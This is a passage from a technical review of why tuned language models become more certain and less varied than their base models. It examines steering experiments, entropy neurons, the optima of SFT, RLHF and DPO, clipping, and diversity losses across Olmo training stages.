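Pooling contexts could by itself produce a positive slope, because both sides of the equation are divided by H and so tend to be large when H is low. Comparing tokens within one context avoids this problem, but replacing "were" with "built" still changes the meaning of the sentence as well as how surprising the token is.

### Steering the representation of surprise

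To change the surprise signal without changing the text, G. and Lindsey altered the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They grouped activations by the surprise of the latest token and averaged each group. The averages lay in order along a curve from low to high surprise. For each group, they subtracted the overall average from the group's average and added half the difference to the activations in the first 40 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's 80 layers.

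Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next-token distribution, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the one-token experiment provided, because the words stayed the same.

The activations also carry information about entropy itself, but changing this information had little effect on the model's actual entropy. When the researchers steered towards activations associated with entropies from 0 to 0.93 nats, the actual entropy changed by 0.04 nats in chat contexts and 0.06 on web text. When they steered surprise over a similar range, the entropy changed by roughly as much as the target value. So a researcher may be able to read a quantity from the activations even though the model's output hardly depends on it. However, the two tests were not identical, and the entropy test changed only layers 4 to 20. The same information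 might have more influence in later layers.

Tuning appears to leave much of this internal representation intact on ordinary text. G. and Lindsey compared eight measures of entropy and surprise at layer 21. On web text, the tuned model's directions for seven of them were similar to the base model's, with average cosines between 0.33 and 0.74. On the tuned model's own chat answers, all eight cosines were negative, between −0.06 and −0.38, although the groups kept much the same relative arrangement for six measures. The chat answers differed from the web text in format and authorship, so either could have caused the change of direction.

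*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that, in all three model families tested, directions taken from base models could still raise or lower the confidence that their tuned versions expressed in words. Stated confidence is different from next-token entropy, but the result suggests that tuning can make a model overconfident without erasing its internal confidence signal.

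### Choosing a topic before the answer begins

A tuned model might also be more certain because the prompt has already led it to a particular topic. G. and Lindsey tested this with eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named a specific topic, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The other pairs covered subjects such as sports, chemical elements and philosophers.

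Researchers drew 50 answers to each open prompt from the base and tuned Llama models at a temperature of 1. In all eight subjects, the tuned model chose its most common topic more often and named fewer different topics. The researchers conclude that the tuned model commits to a topic before its first output token. The samples alone do not show this, because the model could instead make the same narrow choice when it reaches the word that names the topic.

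A second experiment tested whether the tuned model had already chosen what to discuss before it began its answer. The researchers took the first few tokens of its answer to the specific prompt in each pair, such as "Haggis is", and used them as a prefill after both prompts. They then measured the average entropy from token 6 to token 300. In every subject, the tuned model's entropy was higher after the open prompt than after the specific one. This fits the idea that the model had been about to discuss a different food in response to the open prompt.

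In the base model, entropy was lower after the open prompt than after the specific one. G. and Lindsey suggest that the prefill narrowed a question with many possible answers. But the same prefill followed both prompts, and the specific prompt had already named the topic, so the narrowing does not explain the difference.

The tuned model's result could also come from the style of the opening. "Haggis is" begins a description of haggis, whereas an answer to "Think of a food" might begin by introducing the choice. Researchers could separate topic from style by prefilling a typical opening for the open prompt and changing only the food. If the model had already selected a topic, its usual food should lead to lower entropy than an unusual one.

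G. and Lindsey also asked the tuned model whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When someone had, the model's probability of saying so ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across five subjects. After they replaced its stored activations for the open prompt with those for the matching specific prompt, that probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

They interpret this as a comparison between the answer and an intention stored with the user's prompt. However, the specific prompt names haggis, so the model may have compared the answer with the request, and the test doesn't show that the open prompt had produced a choice of food. Replacing only the part of the activations related to surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, which shows that these reports depend on different information from the surprise effect.

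Base models can sometimes plan ahead too. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on 13 programming tasks that the tuned model solved by planning. The base model solved 54 per cent of them, and its activations often contained plans. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, both models planned towards the token "2", but the base model also planned towards a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Tuning may therefore narrow the choice between plans that the base model already forms. However, the tasks all had right answers and were included only if the tuned model solved them.

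### The cascade hypothesis

G. and Lindsey propose that a small initial increase in certainty could grow over the course of an answer:

1. Tuning makes the model more certain about text in the assistant's turn.
2. The model's answers then contain more unsurprising tokens.
3. These tokens lower the entropy of the following predictions, through a response to surprise that the base model already has.
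4. The narrower predictions produce still more unsurprising text.

This might explain why SFT and DPO can lower a model's entropy on its own answers, even though both usually train on text the model didn't write. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes a similar process. As a model generates an answer, the text becomes more like the language it learned in training, which strengthens its initial plan. That plan may still be a poor response to the user's request.

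The one-token results are a problem for the cascade. A confident model's tokens have low surprise, but its entropy is also low, so excess surprise (surprise minus entropy) averages zero at a temperature of 1. With b near zero, step 2 would therefore not lead to step 3. For the cascade to work, either b must be negative, as in the chat setting, or the absolute level of surprise must have an effect. The steering experiment makes the second possibility plausible because the researchers grouped activations by surprise itself, not by excess surprise.

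Sampling settings could also start a cascade. In the earlier example of four words with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a top-p cutoff of 0.9 lowers the average surprise of the sampled words from 1.28 to 1.17 nats. The excess surprise is then negative on average, so the equation predicts a gradual fall in entropy even if b is zero. Yang and colleagues used such a cutoff, which may partly explain why they saw the branching factor fall in base models as well. The results of their random-token substitutions are also consistent with this explanation, because random tokens are extremely surprising.

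A cascade cannot explain the gap between base and tuned models at the first token. G. and Lindsey do not know how the representation of surprise changes the output entropy, how the model distinguishes its own text from other text, or how these effects arise in training. They suspect several cues contribute, including writing style, character traits and stored intentions. One could test the cascade by holding the surprise representation at a neutral level throughout an answer. If the tuned model's entropy still remained far below the base model's, the cascade would explain little of the gap.

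### Neurons that flatten the distribution

To find the parts of the network that set its confidence, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the final layer of several models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons make the activation vector larger in directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores for individual tokens. Layer normalization then rescales the vector to a standard size, which shrinks the part that determines the scores. Smaller scores give a flatter distribution with the same ranking. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and halving the scores gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

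Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons raised entropy when the model was continuing repeated text, which limits the loss if the repetition stops. They also identified neurons that move predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the effect of three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium reduced entropy by more than 3 per cent but changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent.

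Tuning could make a model more certain by weakening its entropy neurons, which would have much the same effect as lowering the temperature. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested this by selecting ten entropy neurons from the last layer of each model. Most were the same in the base and tuned versions, with similar weights, and the researchers concluded that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because neurons with the same weights can still be less active after tuning. A better test would measure the neurons' activity in both models on the same text, then replace the tuned model's activity with the base model's.

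### Changes in the last layers

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how predictions develop from layer to layer. They compared five pairs of base and tuned models on 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Tuning increased the number of these answers by a factor of 10 to 35. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 97 to 1,366.

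To find where this confidence appears, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In Mistral-7B, the two highest-scoring tokens had nearly equal scores through about the first 85 per cent of the layers, and entropy was above 2 nats. The gap between the scores then grew to more than 4 points within three layers, and entropy fell almost to zero. The gap grew similarly late in the base model when it gave a confident answer, but the base model gave far fewer confident wrong answers. Because the researchers selected answers that ended with high confidence, we can't infer from this similarity what tuning changed on ordinary questions.

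Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to the weights, because much of it remained when they gave the tuned models the base models' prompts without a chat template. Their counts only partly support this. For Mistral-7B, the errors rose from 63 to 864 without the template and to 1,630 with it, so about half of the increase remained without the template. Only 15 per cent remained for Llama-3-8B and 34 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The template, or an interaction between the template and the weights, can account for much of the increase.

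Late layers also stand out in *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026), which measured how far each layer's prediction was from the model's final one. In all six pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model reached its final prediction later. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar delay after reinforcement learning. The entropy of the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10, while that of its trained version stayed above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20.

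Zhou then swapped the late feed-forward blocks, which transform the activations at each position separately, between base and tuned models. Putting the tuned blocks into the base model increased the distance from the final prediction in late layers by 0.34 nats, and putting the base blocks into the tuned model reduced it by 0.51 nats. A random change of matching size had almost no effect. The difference between base and tuned models persisted at positions with similar final entropy, so these results concern when a prediction settles, not how concentrated it becomes. Measuring the final entropy after the same swaps would test whether the late blocks also cause the concentration.

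## What the training objectives predict

For most training objectives, we can derive the optimal output distribution and check whether it is narrower than the starting model's. Real training stops short of that optimum, and in reinforcement learning a model can become narrower during training than it would be at the optimum.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Let p be the distribution of example answers to a prompt and π the model's distribution. The average loss, called the cross-entropy, is

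−Σ p(y) log π(y) = H(p) + D(p ‖ π)

where H(p) is the entropy of the example answers and D(p ‖ π) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/π(y)) is the KL divergence, which measures how far π is from p. The model cannot change H(p), and the divergence is zero only when π equals p. SFT therefore teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples. Examples more varied than the model's own answers should raise its entropy, just as narrower ones lower it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports both cases. Some models were more diverse than the target data and some less, and fine-tuning could move them towards it from either side.

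Most datasets contain only one answer per prompt, which complicates this result. Suppose four foods are equally good answers to a prompt, but the dataset contains only "haggis". A model that gives each food a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 nats on this example, while a model that is certain of haggis has a loss of zero. A model can therefore lower its training loss by becoming more certain than the task justifies.

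Other examples limit this effect. If the data contain hundreds of similar requests with different foods as answers, a model can give every answer a probability near 1 only by memorising which food goes with which wording. Otherwise, it gets the lowest average loss by spreading its probability across the foods. Large networks can memorise a good deal, though, especially over several passes through the data. The resulting overconfidence raises the loss on new examples. If the four foods really are equally likely, a model that gives 0.97 to one and 0.01 to each of the others has an average loss of 3.46 nats, against 1.39 for one that gives each food 0.25.

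Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) make the stronger claim in *SED-SFT* that cross-entropy causes mode collapse by driving a model to converge on the single path in its training example. That describes the pressure from one example but not from a varied dataset. In their experiment, the wording of a small Llama model's answers to competition maths problems overlapped more after training with cross-entropy than with two alternative losses, but less than with a third. The comparison does not include the model before training, so it can't show that cross-entropy reduced variety.

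Held-out examples can distinguish a model that has learned narrow data from one that has become too certain. If a model has fitted its data correctly, its average entropy equals its average loss (negative log-probability) on new answers from the same source. Entropy well below that loss would be evidence that the model is not just reproducing narrow data, and would suggest memorisation or something else in the training.

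### Reward with a KL penalty

RLHF usually maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π_ref is a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The reference is usually the model at the end of SFT. Collecting the terms gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives

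π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity. Z cancels when we compare two answers, a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The exponential can turn a mild preference into near certainty. In reward models, the difference between two rewards commonly represents the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. The table applies this rule to two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, and gives the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum.

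| Raters who prefer answer A | Reward difference | A to B at β = 1 | A to B at β = 0.5 | A to B at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |

At β = 1, the model gives each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it, but at β = 0.1 it almost never gives one of the answers, even though nearly a third of raters prefer it.

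Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) argues that maximising reward without the penalty inevitably makes a model degenerate, whereas training with the penalty updates the reference model in light of the reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) credits the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further, presenting a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer with a positive probability under the reference model still has a positive probability at the optimum. However, this rules out collapse only in the strictest sense, since an answer's probability could fall to one in 3.5 billion and still be positive.

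### Collapse by design

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum is often narrow, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training. They call a distribution multimodal only if it gives all high-reward answers a high probability, and they find two common situations in which the optimum does not.

One is a weak penalty combined with unequal rewards. They describe β = 0.001 as a common setting, at which a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as an equally familiar rival. Lowering β does not always favour the answer that the reference model already prefers, however. In one of their simulations, the more familiar of two good answers earned 0.75 and the less familiar one 1.0, with log-probabilities under the reference of about −4.05 and −5.95. The two have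 equal probability at the optimum when

β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

The familiar answer is more probable than the better one only when β is above this value. As predicted, the trained distribution switched to favoring the better answer between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

The other situation is equal rewards, which are normal when an automatic check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For any two correct answers, the exponential then equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was under the reference model, even if that was a thousand to one, whatever the value of β.

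The equal-reward result explains less about the gap between base and tuned models than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the objective adds no variety among correct answers, but not that it removes any. Total entropy can still fall sharply because the tuned model stops giving wrong answers. Suppose a reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and six wrong answers 0.1 each, which amounts to 7.2 effective choices. Removing the wrong answers raises the correct ones to 0.75 and 0.25. That leaves 1.8 effective choices, although the ratio between the correct answers is still three to one.

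GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 in a set format, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which was the likelier answer before training. The equal-reward formula predicts that the two numbers keep their original probability ratio, so it doesn't explain why a run would stop producing one of them, least of all the likelier one. The training process must have narrowed the model's outputs beyond the objective's optimum.

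One proposed remedy adds β log(p_max/p) to the reward of every good answer, where p is the reference model's probability of that answer and p_max is its probability of the most likely good answer in the batch. All good answers then have equal probability at the optimum. Many of the runs with this change produced the answers 1 and 2 almost equally often. Results on creative requests to Qwen3-1.7B were mixed.

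| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Variety of wording | Embedding distance | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO, a standard method | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a standard method | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| Adjusted rewards, usual penalty | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| Adjusted rewards, reversed penalty | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The adjustment made the wording more varied, but the embedding distance was no higher than after ordinary training. The standard errors for distinct kinds of answer are about 0.25, so only the last row clearly differs from the others. Changing the target therefore didn't restore the variety of meaning that ordinary training had removed.

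The reversed penalty in the last row is D(π_ref ‖ π), which many researchers expect to preserve more variety because it punishes a model for dropping anything the reference model produces. GX-Chen and colleagues derive a different optimum for it,

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded answers keep their old ratio here too, so the direction of the penalty does not rescue unlikely correct answers. It may still affect entropy during training. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the usual direction gave better maths results on a small Qwen model, and the suggested reason is that the reversed one keeps entropy higher than is useful there.

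*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the reward term. It argues that maximising average reward pushes the model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only resists this push. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that the trained model produces each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. The disagreement is partly about wording, since the penalty's strength and the reward differences jointly determine the optimum.

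The formula also applies only when training includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference, and Lambert points out in a lecture on RLHF that RLVR does not always include one. Olmo 3's Think models had no such penalty in their reinforcement learning stage, and Karouzos and colleagues found that this stage slightly raised the models' semantic diversity. Where there is a penalty, the most direct evidence against the account would be a model that reached its optimum reward but stayed just as narrow as β rose a hundredfold.

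### Raters' preference for familiar text

If many answers are equally good, a small systematic bias in the ratings can decide between them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Verbalized Sampling*: raters favour typical text. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before and judge easily processed statements to be truer. Their model of the reward is

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

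where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. They use the base model's probability as the measure of typicality. Putting this reward into the KL-regularized optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

The second factor is the same for equally good answers, so the optimum raises their reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, as a temperature below 1 would. If three such answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, the power is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing them by their sum of 0.16 gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, which reduces the effective choices from 2.8 to 1.9.

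Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. They estimated how strongly a difference in average log-probability per token predicted which answer was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

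In a broader check on four preference datasets, five smaller base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, where chance would be 50. On OpenAI's human-rated summaries, the range was only 51.6 to 56.4 per cent. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, one of the other datasets, so agreement there is not direct evidence of what people prefer.

These results show an association between typicality and preference, but raters may have been responding to something else, such as clarity or completeness, which can differ between equally correct answers. Length could also matter. A model's predictions tend to become more certain as an answer goes on, which raises the average log-probability of longer answers. If raters favour longer answers for their detail, this alone would produce a positive α.

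The size of the effect is even less certain, because the estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the average is one hundredth of the total, so α = 0.57 corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula. At β = 0.1 the power is then 1.06, which would hardly change the probabilities. Using 0.57 directly would give a power of 6.7, and the most likely of the three answers above would then have a probability of 0.97. The preference data therefore support the direction of the effect, but not an effect large enough to explain mode collapse.

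The formula also assumes that the same model is used in the penalty and to define typical text. If the penalty uses the SFT model instead, the optimum multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β, and may favour different answers.

One easily tested consequence is that, among equally good answers, the bias can sharpen the reference model's preferences but cannot reverse them. Llama fits this pattern, since its base model already picked the number 7 slightly more often than other numbers, and the tuned model picks it more often still. It would count against the account if preference tuning concentrated probability on an answer that the reference model had ranked low and that was no better than the others, or if training on pairs matched for typicality reduced variety just as much.

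### Rejected answers in DPO

DPO has the same optimum in theory but reaches it without a separate reward model. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, it minimises −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and

m = β [ log(π(c)/π_ref(c)) − log(π(d)/π_ref(d)) ]

The loss falls as the margin m grows. Doubling the probability of the chosen answer increases m as much as halving that of the rejected one, but only the halving can continue indefinitely. If the chosen answer starts at a probability of 0.1, the model can raise it at most tenfold, to 1.

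If the data recorded that raters had split 70 to 30 on a pair, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 0.85, and training would stop increasing the margin there. Most datasets record only a single verdict per pair, so the loss has no lowest point. Training then always pushes the margin higher, whatever the value of β, although the push weakens as the margin grows.

The effect of lowering a rejected answer's probability depends on how likely that answer was. In the earlier example, four words have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If training adjusts their scores directly, lowering the log-probability of the last word reduces its score and raises each other word's score by an amount proportional to that word's current probability. One step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.46, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.03, and the number of effective choices falls from 3.6 to 3.1. The most likely word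 gains the most, while the third word loses a little even though it was not rejected. If the most likely word is rejected instead, the same step slightly raises the number of effective choices.

DPO should therefore narrow a model most when the rejected answers were already unlikely, which is plausible when other models wrote them. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the suppression of rejected answers to this imbalance, and other work in which the freed probability went to answers the developers had not intended. In a real network, answers also share words, and their probabilities depend on the same weights, so lowering the probability of a rejected answer can lower that of a similar chosen one.

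Tracking the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers during DPO training can test whether suppressing the rejected answers lowers the model's entropy. If entropy fell while the rejected answers kept roughly their original probability, suppression could not be the cause. The explanation would also be weaker if entropy fell just as much when the rejected answers were among the model's most likely outputs before training.

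### Entropy during reinforcement learning

The optimum does not describe how a model changes along the way. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, study the change in entropy from step to step. For a small change Δz in the scores that produce the probabilities,

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

where the covariance is an average under the model's own distribution. Entropy falls when training raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. In the simplest form of the update, the change in score is proportional to the advantage, which is how much better than average a choice turned out.

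Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only the first is correct, its advantage is 0.5 and the others' is −0.5. The covariance is then about 0.17, and entropy falls. If only the third is correct, the covariance is about −0.12, so entropy rises at first and falls once the third answer has become the most likely. When a model is already good at the task before training, its most likely answer is usually correct, as in the first case. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive during training.

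They also found that, in runs with nothing to hold entropy up, performance R followed

R = −a · exp(H) + b

with constants a and b fitted to the run. Performance therefore rises steadily as the effective choices, exp(H), disappear, and it stops at b − a, when only one is left. The models in effect paid for reward with entropy.

This process may explain why so many of the runs with the numbers 1 and 2 collapsed. The ordinary gradient changes an answer's score by its probability times its advantage. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and all other answers are wrong. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4, but a step of size 1 raises the more likely answer's score by 0.16 and the other's by only 0.08. The ratio of their probabilities therefore grows even though their rewards are equal. Chance also matters because a model can't receive a reward for an answer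 it happens not to sample. An online post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes mode collapse to the update rule and proposes an alternative that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

The equation for ΔH is close to a mathematical identity, so experiments are unlikely to refute it for small steps. The claim that rewards produce the positive covariance could still be wrong. If entropy fell steadily while likely tokens had no higher advantages than unlikely ones, the fall would need another cause.

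### Clipping under random rewards

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy*, Park and colleagues (2025) gave models random rewards, unrelated to their answers, and entropy still fell. With such rewards, no token has a higher advantage than another on average, so the reward cannot have favoured the likely tokens.

Some researchers attribute this concentration of probability to clipping, which common reinforcement learning methods use to limit each update. These methods compute the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. When the advantage is positive, they stop rewarding increases in the ratio above 1 + ε, and when it is negative, they stop rewarding decreases below 1 − ε.

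With the clipping parameter ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. A token at 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit restricts increases for unlikely tokens but not for very likely ones. This lowers entropy. The lower limit raises entropy, mostly by keeping unlikely tokens from becoming even less likely. Park and colleagues found that the upper limit has the larger effect at standard settings. If entropy fell just as fast under random rewards with the upper limit removed, clipping would not explain the fall.

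Clipping and reward-driven covariance act during reinforcement learning, so they cannot explain narrowness that is already present after SFT, as it was in some of the Tulu models. Both can add to it later. Comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning measures their combined effect, unless a run with random rewards is used to separate them.

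## Tracing concentration through training stages and datasets

Developers of fully open models publish intermediate checkpoints between the base model and the final tuned model. Researchers can run the same task on each checkpoint to see at which stage the probabilities concentrate.

### Branching factor after each stage

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of OLMo 2 checkpoints on their story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent for SFT.

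They ran the same task on checkpoints from RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, two open-source projects for preference training. SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Starting from the SFT model, DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF) each reduced it to about 2.17. SFT lowered entropy by 0.54 nats per token, and DPO or PPO lowered it by another 0.08, so SFT accounts for nearly nine tenths of the total drop.

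Another version, trained with iterative DPO, kept more of its branching factor. Iterative DPO repeatedly collects preferences on the model's latest answers and updates the reference model. Yang and colleagues suggest that these fresh answers expose the model to possibilities missing from a fixed set of preference pairs. But they describe PPO as an offline method, like ordinary DPO, although PPO normally trains on answers the model has just generated. If training on fresh answers were enough to preserve variety, PPO should have preserved it too. The updated reference model or the particular preference data may matter more.

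The large share attributed to SFT also includes any effect of the chat template, since only the tuned models used one. Running the SFT checkpoints without the template would show how much of the first drop comes from training.

The two OLMo 2 sizes went through the same sequence of training methods, but the ranking of the stages by how much they concentrated the model reversed between sizes. Knowing that a stage used SFT or DPO is therefore not enough to predict how much it concentrates a model. The comparison covers only one model of each size and one task, so it is hard to tell whether size caused the reversal.

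### Next tokens and finished stories

In an earlier study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues used a series of models trained in a controlled pipeline and measured the diversity of next-token predictions separately from that of finished outputs. They found that SFT and the reward-based stage affected the two differently, so the stage that reduces one kind of diversity the most may not be the one that most reduces the other.

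The choice of measure may explain a disagreement about which training stage reduces OLMo 2 7B's diversity most. Peeperkorn and colleagues sampled stories from its SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints, and from those of the earlier OLMo 7B. Karouzos and colleagues cite them as finding the steepest loss of diversity at DPO, whereas the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B fell most at SFT. A model could lose many of its next-word options at SFT and still write about a range of subjects until DPO. Different prompts may also contribute to the disagreement, since Peeperkorn and colleagues supplied the first words of every story.

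### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of training stages, using 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three checkpoints from the Think line, three from the Instruct line, and six RL-Zero models. Four of the RL-Zero models were trained on maths, code, instruction following and a general mixture respectively, and the other two came from longer runs on maths and code.

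The 15 tasks ranged from summaries and programming to stories and questions about values. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, with about 500 prompts for most tasks. The table gives the average change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
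|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Measured by Vendi score, the base model gave about 3.4 effectively different answers out of 16, and the final Think and Instruct models gave about 1.8. The low temperature explains little of this. Switching the base model from its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1, to the study's settings reduced its diversity by only 11 per cent on average.

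Think collapsed at SFT, as Karouzos and colleagues report. Instruct also lost more diversity at SFT than at DPO, on average and on nine of the 15 tasks, although they describe it as collapsing at DPO. On stories, for example, it lost 49 points at SFT and 9 at DPO. It lost more at DPO on news summaries, algebra, geometry, CRUXEval and TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. On CRUXEval, it lost 9 points at SFT and 63 at DPO. On GSM8K, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

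They also state that Think lost more than Instruct at SFT on all 15 tasks, but their detailed results show this for only 13, with almost no difference on HumanEval. Instruct lost more on the other two, IFEval and WildBench (a collection of difficult requests from real users).

RL-Zero retained 93 per cent of its variety, which shows that reinforcement learning does not necessarily make a model much less varied. But most of the RL-Zero models also improved little, and a model that has hardly changed will keep most of its variety. The RL-Zero models' accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50 to 61 per cent, compared with 56 for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think.

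The longer code run is more informative. It raised HumanEval accuracy from 1.6 to 66.5 per cent, and the mean distance between answers still rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. But its correct programs were very similar to one another, with a distance of only 0.071.

Karouzos and colleagues also infer that more specific rewards narrow a model more. The instruction-following version kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity on average and the code version 88 per cent, with maths in between. The general version does not fit this ranking, because its average works out at about 87 per cent, slightly below code. The instruction-following average also depends heavily on CRUXEval, where the distance between answers doubled, and would be about 93 per cent without that task. Each version was also trained on different prompts, so the reward was not the only difference between them.

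### Removing errors and narrowing correct answers

A model can lose diversity because it makes fewer different mistakes or because its correct answers become more alike. To separate these causes, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers could be checked automatically. For each prompt, they computed the mean distance between all 16 of a model's answers, and between only the correct ones when there were at least two. If the distance falls by as much among correct answers as among all answers, removing errors does not explain the loss.

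The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column shows the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Share of the fall found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
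| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

On IFEval, the base model satisfied the instructions in 45 per cent of first attempts, and its successful answers varied almost as much as its answers overall. Tuning therefore removed a lot of variety among answers that followed the instructions. On HumanEval, almost all of the base model's programs failed, and the few that worked were already fairly similar. Most of the diversity lost there was among failed programs, so its loss would matter to few users.

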